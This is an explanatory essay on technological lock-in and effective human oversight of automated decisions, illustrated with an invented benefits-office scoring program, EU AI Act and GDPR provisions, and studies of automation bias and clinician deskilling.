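The QWERTY keyboard is a well-known example of a system that became hard to change. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters so that his typewriter's type bars would jam less often. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, but few people adopted it, although the economist Paul David repeated a claim that it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

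Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak layout. *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a blog post, describes two studies with conflicting results. Typists retrained on Dvorak became up to 75 per cent faster in a 1944 US Navy study, but QWERTY did at least as well as Dvorak in a 1956 government study. Liebowitz and Margolis found significant flaws in the Navy study. If they are right, typists lost little by keeping QWERTY, and the example shows that a standard can last but not that it did any harm.

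Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) object more broadly, in *Path Dependence*, that writers on lock-in confuse different situations. A man who parts his hair on the left all his life because he once happened to do so has lost nothing. A factory owner may regret a choice of machinery but could not have known better at the time, and may be right to keep it now because of the cost of replacing it. The market has failed only if people passed up a feasible alternative whose benefits would have exceeded all the costs of switching. They found no proven case of this in private markets, where somebody can usually profit by rescuing people from a bad standard. The maker of a much better keyboard, for example, could offer typists free lessons.

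This is a strong reply to the claim that markets often choose the wrong technology, but it matters less for oversight. The factory owner is still stuck with the machinery, whether or not economists would call the result efficient. And in the benefits office, the people who could replace the program are not the people it harms. Suppose a replacement would cost the office £2 million, save it £1 million and save applicants £3 million. The total savings would exceed the cost, but the office would lose £1 million, and no rival office can profit by offering applicants a better service. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves said that less is known about lock-in outside markets.

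### How a program becomes part of an office

Hughes's evidence concerns whole industries over decades, but a single office could go through something similar in a few years. Suppose the benefits office receives 600 claims a day. A caseworker who reads every file in full closes 12 a day, so the office employs 50 caseworkers. Then it buys the scoring program, which lets a caseworker close 60.

At first the office could stop using the program at any time, because the caseworkers still follow the old procedure and look at the score afterwards. The old procedure gradually lapses without anyone abolishing it. When the rules on household income change, the supplier updates the program, but nobody updates the caseworkers' checklist. Since ten people can now handle all the claims, the head of service doesn't replace staff who retire or resign. Recruits learn the job with a score on the screen and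 may never learn to judge a claim without one, a risk that researchers have measured in other occupations.

Meanwhile, data and contracts come to depend on the supplier. The office redesigns its application form to collect the information the program needs, and it stores past decisions in the supplier's categories. The tribunal buys software that reads the supplier's files. The office signs a five-year contract, with a fee for leaving early, in return for a discount. Targets then change to fit the program, as in Winner's reverse adaptation. The finance ministry sets a budget for ten caseworkers, and a minister promises every applicant a decision within a week.

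By this point the manual fallback has disappeared, although nobody decided to remove it. If a court ordered the office to switch the program off, ten caseworkers would close at most 120 of a day's 600 claims. The backlog would grow by at least 480 claims a day, or 9,600 over twenty working days. To keep up, the office would need 40 more caseworkers and someone who still knew how to train them.

Each of these steps saved money or effort, and the office could have reversed most of them easily at the time. The problem is timing, as in Collingridge's dilemma, but on a small scale. If the office learns of wrongful suspensions mainly through appeals that take six months, but starts cutting posts after four, it begins to give up the alternative before it can know whether it needs it. It could avoid this by keeping the posts for a year and paying the salaries. An office with a strong union or a stubborn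 head of service might well do so, and an invented example cannot show how many real offices take all of these steps.

Even in an office that fully depends on the system, some changes remain easy. An official could raise the threshold from 70 to 90 in an afternoon. Replacing the supplier might take a year, and going back to unaided casework might take several. People who say that nobody can change the system any more are usually thinking of a return to unaided casework, but raising the threshold could prevent many wrongful suspensions.

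### Whether language models are easier to replace

The scoring program does one job and depends on one set of records. Many organisations now use large language models, which accept instructions and documents in ordinary language and are in some ways much easier to replace. If the office has a model summarise each claim, it can send the same claim and instructions to another company's model and compare the results the same day. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and the office can download some models for free and run them on its own computers.

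In terms of Arthur's model, a buyer of summaries gains little from other offices using the same supplier. If each earlier adopter adds 0.005 to a technology's value instead of 0.5, a supplier needs a lead of more than 800 adopters, instead of 8, before everyone follows. Suppliers also retire older models every few years, which forces customers to practise moving to new ones, whereas the owner of a power station could go decades without such practice.

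Replacement becomes harder once people rely on how a particular model behaves. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying subscribers within days because so many users complained. An organisation has to change its procedures as well as its habits. Suppose an office uses a model to summarise claims, and the old and new models each leave out an important fact in 5 per cent of summaries, but the old one tends to omit casual earnings and the new one tends to omit lodgers. Caseworkers who have learned to check for missing earnings will be checking for the wrong omission. The office has to test the new model on past claims, revise its instructions and retrain its staff. AI agents add to the work because they need access to records, permission to act, and logs that an auditor can read, and the office may have set these up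 with the supplier's tools.

Legislators can make it easier to change supplier, but they can't bring back the caseworkers who left. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch and, as adopted, bans switching fees from January 2027.

An office that can change suppliers may still be unable to do without AI. A manager who knows that three other companies could take over the work next week has less reason to keep people who can do it by hand. The office would then depend less on any one company but more on automation in general. Switching models also does little for an applicant if the caseworker still has sixty files to close.

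In *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, Héder (2021) argued that AI raises the potential for lock-in, which he defined as the ability of a limited set of actors to force later generations onto a certain technological path. This is a form of determinism that some people impose on others, whereas Ellul thought nobody was in control. In Héder's view, digital technology has great potential for lock-in because copying it costs almost nothing. AI has more, because it can be software and an autonomous agent at the same time.

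Easy copying also helps people get out of a system, since a replacement can spread as fast as the original did. Its main danger is that it leaves less time in which the system is easy to correct. American power companies took sixty years to get from 5-megawatt turbines to 1,000-megawatt ones, while a ministry could install a scoring program in 200 offices within weeks, before the first appeal reaches a tribunal. Héder's point about agents is more worrying, because staff who are given a better tool still know the work, but if an agent requests the bank records, writes to the applicant and stops the payment, after a few years there may be nobody in the office who has ever done these things.

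An office could apply Collingridge's remedy by having caseworkers decide one claim in ten without AI. If it receives 600 claims a day, five people would decide 60 of them unaided, at twelve each. Nine more can handle the other 540 with the program, so the office needs 14 caseworkers instead of ten. It would keep some people who could do the work unaided and train others. If it chose the claims at random, it could also compare the two groups to learn what difference the program makes. However, it would have to employ 40 per cent more caseworkers every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

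## What an overseer needs in order to change outcomes

Even if an office kept enough caseworkers to do without its scoring program, it would still have to find out whether the people overseeing the program make any difference. To do that, it has to compare what happens when caseworkers check the program with what would happen if nobody did. Comparing the program's decisions with unaided casework tests only the program.

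### Two copies of one office

Leverage is the difference an overseer makes to outcomes. In the benefits office, this means comparing what happens when a caseworker approves or rejects each suspension the program recommends with what would happen if the same program's suspensions took effect automatically on the same claims. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same applicant, but the office could randomly assign claims to the two arrangements and compare the groups. More simply, it could store each recommendation before the caseworker opens the file and later compare it with the final decision.

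People easily mistake presence, authority or responsibility for leverage. A caseworker can sit at his desk all day, with written authority to reject any score, and change nothing. He can be responsible for a suspension, in the sense that his name is on the letter and he will face the complaint, even if the suspension would have happened without him. A caseworker can also use leverage badly, for example by releasing payments to everyone from his own village. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls oversight effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is leverage used well.

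The override rate, the share of outputs that an overseer rejects or changes, is easy to collect but a poor measure of the overseer's ability to change outcomes. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 200 correct recommendations. One reads every file and agrees with every recommendation, while the other approves all 200 without reading them. Both have an override rate of zero. If the next 200 recommendations include ten errors, the careful caseworker might reject eight of them, while the other still rejects none. An office therefore has to measure this ability on cases that include errors. If its program rarely makes errors, the office may have to plant some and make sure that they never reach a real applicant.

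### The four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and give four conditions a person needs to meet to do that: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the power to affect the relevant part of the world. How much a person needs depends on the task. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of an admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the program's ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. The caseworker's "release" button would be a pseudo-option if it only put the payment in a queue that nobody looked at for two months.

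Epistemic access means having enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. Suppose the applicant scored 82 because an outdated record lists her employed brother as living with her. If the caseworker's screen shows only "household income" as the reason, he can't tell that the score rests on a mistake.

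A person has self-control, in this sense, if they can choose any of the courses of action open to them and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. The caseworker has the opposite problem, because sixty files in an eight-hour day leave him eight minutes for each, even if he takes no breaks.

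An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. The caseworker may well want to treat applicants fairly, but he also wants to keep his job, and his supervisor counts how many files he closes.

Sterz and colleagues argue that meeting the first three conditions is enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This definition is useful because it explains why telling overseers to take responsibility achieves little if they lack the power or knowledge to act. But it treats effectiveness as all or nothing, although each condition comes in degrees. A caseworker with eight minutes for a file knows more than one with two minutes and less than one with forty. An overseer can also have leverage without meeting all four conditions. A caseworker who releases every payment because it takes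 fewer clicks has a great deal of leverage. He will help the honest applicants, but he will also pay every false claim.

### Control over a system and control over goals

Philosophers have also asked when people control a system as a whole, whether or not anyone checks its individual outputs. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

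Suppose the office wants to stop payments only to people who are lying. If the program gives high scores to people whose working hours change every week, because irregular income resembles concealed income, the program fails to track the office's reasons. Tracing fails if the supplier's engineers understand the score but believe the caseworkers make the decisions, while the caseworkers, who don't understand the score, believe it determines the outcome.

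A system can meet both conditions even when its overseer has no leverage. The program might follow the office's reasons so well that no caseworker ever needs to step in, while an official understands it and answers for its effects. But a caseworker who corrects forty errors a week has leverage over a program that tracks the wrong reasons. Tracking is a good standard for judging a program's design, but the office can't use it to determine what it gains by paying someone to check the results.

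Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control without reference to machines: people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, so control over the fields isn't enough. The condition about foregone conclusions serves much the same purpose as the second world in the definition of leverage, because achieving something that would have happened anyway doesn't show control.

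Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the different parts of an organisation must also be compatible. The caseworker lacks requisite variety, because his two buttons don't let him pay half the rent while an investigator looks into the claim. His target of sixty files also conflicts with the office's aim of paying the right people.

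On this account, control depends on whose goals one considers and at what level. The head of service, who wants a decision on every claim within a week, may be fully in control while the caseworker, who wants no honest person to lose her rent money, is not. The account usefully shows that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. But it also allows people to seem in control by settling for easier goals, which Winner called reverse adaptation. Chin and colleagues treat replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way of losing control, but somebody still has to judge which goals are productive.

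### What happens to 200 errors

This invented example shows how an overseer can lose influence at each step between an error and its correction. Suppose the program recommends 10,000 suspensions, and 200 of them are wrong because the applicant is honest. The program automatically suspends the payment if nobody opens the file by evening, so only 80 per cent of the errors reach a caseworker in time. Caseworkers notice 40 per cent of the errors that reach them. They act on 75 per cent of those they notice and let the rest go because rejecting a score requires a supervisor's signature. Ninety per cent of their corrections hold, and the rest fail because the program scores the claim again overnight and suspends the payment.

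errors removed = 200 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 43

| Step | Rate | Errors that get past this step | Errors removed if this rate alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error reaches a caseworker in time | 80% | 160 | 54 |
| The caseworker notices it | 40% | 64 | 108 |
| The caseworker acts on it | 75% | 48 | 58 |
| The correction holds | 90% | 43 | 48 |

Three of the four rates seem high, but 157 of the 200 errors remain. Each rate is conditional on the step before it, so the 40 per cent applies only to the 160 errors that reach a caseworker. An experiment that showed reviewers every error and found that they noticed 40 per cent would measure only this step. The rates can also affect each other. If the office sent every recommendation to the same caseworkers, all 200 errors would reach them in time, but they would have a quarter more files to read. If they then noticed only 30 per cent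 of the errors, they would remove about 40, slightly fewer than before.

Caseworkers also make mistakes. They see 80 per cent of the 9,800 correct recommendations, which is 7,840. If they reject 1 per cent of these, they add about 78 errors, each of them a false claim that the office pays. The total is then 235 errors, compared with 200 without the caseworkers. They have considerable leverage, having changed about 121 outcomes, but they have increased the number of errors. Because correct recommendations are far more common than wrong ones, the caseworkers would have to reject fewer than about one in 180 of the correct ones they see to reduce the total.

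Counting errors gives a wrongful suspension the same weight as a wrongful payment. If the office thought one wrongful suspension was as bad as two wrongful payments, preventing 43 wrongful suspensions would outweigh adding 78 wrongful payments. So whether this oversight helps depends on a judgement about harm as well as on the rates. These rates are made up, but researchers have measured how often reviewers notice errors and how often officials override recommendations at work.

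### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse any output, and bring the system to a safe stop. Suppliers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety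 or fundamental rights.

These rules strengthen causal power most, by requiring that overseers have authority and be able to override and stop the system. They also help considerably with epistemic access, by requiring training and a system that overseers can understand. They do less for self-control. Knowing about automation bias might help a caseworker resist it, and "support" could include enough time for each file, but neither article mentions time. The articles also don't deal directly with intentions, so an office could train its caseworkers thoroughly and still judge them by the number of files they close. A regulator could object that this is not effective oversight, but the articles set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

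Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each independently notices 40 per cent of false matches, both will miss 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), so together they will stop 64 per cent. The gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same ones. The rule has a large exception. The EU or a member state can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

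These duties had not taken effect by December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A benefits office that installed a scoring program in 2026 could therefore run it for four years before these rules applied, and in that time it could lose the staff who are able to work without the program.

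Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by having somebody press a button after each score.

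In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union closed a similar loophole. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the details secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender would generally be unable to give her one. It left the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid exception.

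The ruling concerned two separate organisations, so it does not directly settle the position of a caseworker who uses a program in his own office. But the court considered how much the score influenced the outcome as well as who made the final decision, so its test is close to the idea of leverage. If caseworkers suspend nearly everyone who scores above 70, an applicant could argue strongly that the score is the decision. The office might answer that its caseworkers read every file and agree because the program is nearly always right. A high rate of agreement cannot refute this, because a careful reviewer and one who never reads the files could both have an override rate of zero. In either case, the applicant needs an explanation of her score.

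Where an automated decision is lawful, the person affected has at least the right to have a human review it, to give their side and to contest the result. This right supports causal power, since it would mean little if the reviewer could not change the decision. It also supports epistemic access, because the applicant can tell the reviewer that her brother moved out in March. It does not directly ensure that the reviewer is attentive or well-intentioned, and it helps only people who know they can ask for a review.

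### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen to people who are responsible for an automated system but have little control over it. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, and this protects the technical system. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, one of Elish's cases, many people blamed the operators, who had cut back the emergency cooling water. But the operators thought a stuck-open valve was closed because of a light on their control panel, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

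In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access, so they did not deserve all the blame they received. People in such a position may sense this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These were the overseers' judgments of their own part in the accident, and a court or a newspaper might judge them differently.

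Fear of blame can also reduce an overseer's leverage. Suppose a caseworker who approves a wrongful suspension can say that he followed the score, while one who releases a false claim has to explain why he ignored it. Approving the suspension is then the safer choice, even when he has doubts. In the invented example, caseworkers would then act on fewer than 75 per cent of the errors they notice. An office could correct the imbalance by asking for reasons for both approvals and overrides, or by not punishing careful overrides that turn out to be wrong.

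### Oversight as a permit for faulty systems

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a more radical criticism in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Many of them let a government use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. Washington State allowed its agencies to use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions if these received "meaningful human review". Green argued that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, give officials a false sense of security, and let suppliers and agencies shift accountability onto front-line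 staff.

Leverage, as defined here, does not measure this harm, because it compares an overseen program with the same program running alone. If the law forbids the office to run the program alone, the alternative may be no program. Suppose caseworkers without the program would have wrongly suspended 100 honest applicants over the same period. The overseers remove 43 of the program's 200 wrongful suspensions, so they have leverage, but 157 honest applicants still lose their payments, 57 more than if the office had never bought the program. If unaided caseworkers would have made 300 such errors, the same oversight rule would have allowed an improvement. Green's argument is therefore strongest where a program is worse than the work it replaces and the promise of oversight gets it approved.

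Green proposed to replace these rules with what he called institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency but cause some delay. His criticism applies to people who judge individual outputs as the algorithm produces them, so it does not extend to courts, regulators or the public bodies he wants to strengthen.

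### Designing better oversight

Many researchers argue that oversight that works badly should be designed better. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. They describe one technique that gives people only the cases where they are most likely to help. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. Restricting people's choices in this way made decisions more accurate on certain tasks. However, if the only answer in the set is wrong, nobody sees the case.

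The overseer's task also needs to be designed. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI system had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to make and contact with other overseers. Such changes could plausibly improve a caseworker's intentions and attention, but the workshops collected people's experiences and ideas for better screens, and did not test whether those screens would help anyone catch more errors.

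This reply is compatible with much of Green's argument. Gaube and colleagues accept that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and that bad designs can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They recommend several layers of oversight, so that safety does not depend on one person checking outputs as they appear. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, while a developer watches for a decline in the system's accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports.

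In the benefits office, the second layer could matter more than the first. Suppose a developer studies six months of successful appeals, finds that 80 of every 200 wrongful suspensions fall on people with irregular working hours, and corrects the program without creating new errors. The correction would prevent more wrongful suspensions than the 43 that caseworkers remove. But the developer can find the pattern only after many people have lost their payments and appealed, and until then only the caseworker can protect them.

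## Whether reviewers notice AI errors: experiments

A caseworker can protect an applicant only if he notices that her score is wrong. In the invented example with 200 wrongful suspensions, this was the weakest step, because caseworkers noticed only 40 per cent of the errors that reached them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people who supervise machines tend to be bad at noticing errors. Researchers have since tested how often people catch a machine's mistakes and what might help them catch more.

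### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers can't work out how to automate. People then mostly watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a computer requires skill, and people keep a skill by using it. An operator who adjusts a furnace by hand every day knows how it responds. After five years of watching a computer adjust it, he knows less, and he has to step in when the furnace is already behaving strangely. His successor may never have adjusted one. Watching is also difficult, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the firm installed the computer because it makes better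 decisions than the operator, he may be unable to tell whether a particular decision is right.

A more reliable machine therefore tends to have a less capable supervisor, since rare failures give him little practice or reason to stay alert. Suppose the benefits program recommends 200 wrongful suspensions and caseworkers catch 40 per cent of them, which leaves 120. The supplier then improves the program to make only 50 such errors, but the caseworkers have grown used to its being right and catch only 20 per cent, which leaves 40. Applicants are much better off, but the caseworkers now prevent 10 wrongful suspensions instead of 80, and they will be badly prepared if a later update makes the program worse. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

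### Why people miss errors

A caseworker who can't know that the applicant's brother moved out in March has no evidence against the score, so accepting it isn't automation bias, and a warning about bias won't help him. Physicians reading mammograms can see the evidence for themselves. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* reports that experienced physicians in earlier studies failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33 to 48 per cent of cases, which means they overruled it more than half the time.

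Anchoring is a more general tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A caseworker who would have put an applicant's risk at 40 might put it at 65 after seeing a score of 82. Anchoring doesn't depend on trusting machines, so he might do the same if a colleague had suggested 82.

Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Even in short sessions, people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated luggage images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier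 and Wachter (2024) warned hospitals against relying on doctors' watchfulness to make AI safe.

People also reject good advice. In an experiment with radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in a fact-checking experiment also responded too little to the AI's predictions, in large part because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Yet they made less effort when the AI was confident, much as Bainbridge would have expected. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to give good predictions even less weight, without getting them to make more effort when the AI is confident.

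### An AI that got steadily worse

A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians would notice a failing AI. As Neely (2026) describes it in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. In the last block, they deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent at the start to about 58 per cent at the end.

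The physicians' score of 58 per cent in the last block is better than it looks. If the AI gave no right answers in that block, a physician who accepted all of them would have scored zero, so the physicians must have rejected well over half of its answers. Some of their remaining mistakes may also have come from the difficulty of heart sounds, which physicians misclassify even without AI. In one way, they did worse in the first block. If the AI was right nine times out of ten there, overriding it lowered their accuracy by about 9 points, compared with a gain of about 58 points in the last block.

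They were much worse at recognising that the system had changed. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) said without being asked that it had deteriorated, and 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when the researchers asked directly. Many must have rejected one answer after another without concluding that the AI was failing. In a hospital, recognising the deterioration would matter more than correcting any single answer, because nobody withdraws or repairs a system unless somebody reports that it has gone wrong. According to Neely, the researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

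One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. This did not improve performance, and in the last block that group scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The result is odd because holding on to an independent view should have helped when the AI was always wrong. A first view may protect people only if they are fairly sure of it. A physician who has guessed about a faint murmur may abandon the guess when the AI disagrees. Chance may also have contributed, as each group had only about 24 members if the researchers divided them equally.

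Other research supports the theory behind the technique. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which clinicians deferred to the AI more if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. But deferring less improves decisions only when people's own judgement is good enough. A benefits office could test its caseworkers' judgement by recording their first views and checking them against the results of appeals.

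The heart-sound trial tested only one diagnostic skill, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Few real systems fail as abruptly as the one in the trial, and a slower decline would probably be harder to notice.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

A reviewer who keeps an AI's figure may be deferring to the AI, or he may be anchoring on the figure as he would whoever supplied it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated these possibilities in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In one version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh, while in the other only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers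 randomly assigned which version each teacher saw and whether the teacher read that a colleague or an AI had proposed the mark.

The teachers then gave their own marks. If they had all kept the 5, their marks would have been 3 points away from the fair mark.

| Proposed mark | Label | Average distance from the fair mark | Share of the 3-point error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
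| Too harsh | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too lenient | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too lenient | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

After allowing for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, when the mark was too harsh. They found no significant difference when the mark was too lenient, though the data were compatible with anything from a decrease of 0.64 points to an increase of 0.41. But when they analysed both groups together, they confirmed that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

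On average, the teachers removed between a third and a half of the error. The list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out, but they left much of the error in place, even when the mark came from a colleague. Most of the failure therefore had nothing to do with AI. Anchoring probably explains some of it, and some teachers may have thought the five answers deserved different weights. Under either label, they corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones, perhaps because teachers dislike taking marks away from a student.

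In the benefits office, a wrongful suspension is the equivalent of a harsh mark. If caseworkers behaved like these teachers, labelling the score AI-generated would make them slightly worse at protecting honest applicants but not noticeably worse at stopping false claims.

Goulas and colleagues are less convincing about why the label mattered. They attribute much of its effect to teachers' belief that a harsh AI is a competent one. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, so some teachers may have been justifying those marks. They also report that teachers rated the colleague's ability above the AI's in both situations. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences between groups could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea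 that people who are comfortable with technology make better overseers.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

To test Bainbridge's point about lost practice, researchers have to observe what people do when the machine is off. They have been able to do this with colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

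Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, and the data were compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

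This was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so anything else that changed that winter might explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but acknowledged that the increase could have affected the result.

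Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, added that the two groups of patients probably still differed after the adjustments. She also noted that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect what they find. Doctors with nearly twice as many examinations might have hurried.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no more than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps they had lost so much skill that the tool could not make up for it. It is at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would also explain part of the fall without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same in both periods, so there was no sign that doctors had begun to miss the more dangerous growths.

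A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after the AI was removed. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. In Poland, exposure to AI was associated with 31 per cent lower odds of finding an adenoma, while the Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 24 per cent in either group.

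Both findings can be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people work unaided again. The inexperienced doctors may also have lost some skill by using AI but gained more from another year or two of practice. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his co-authors on the Polish study described it as a way to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

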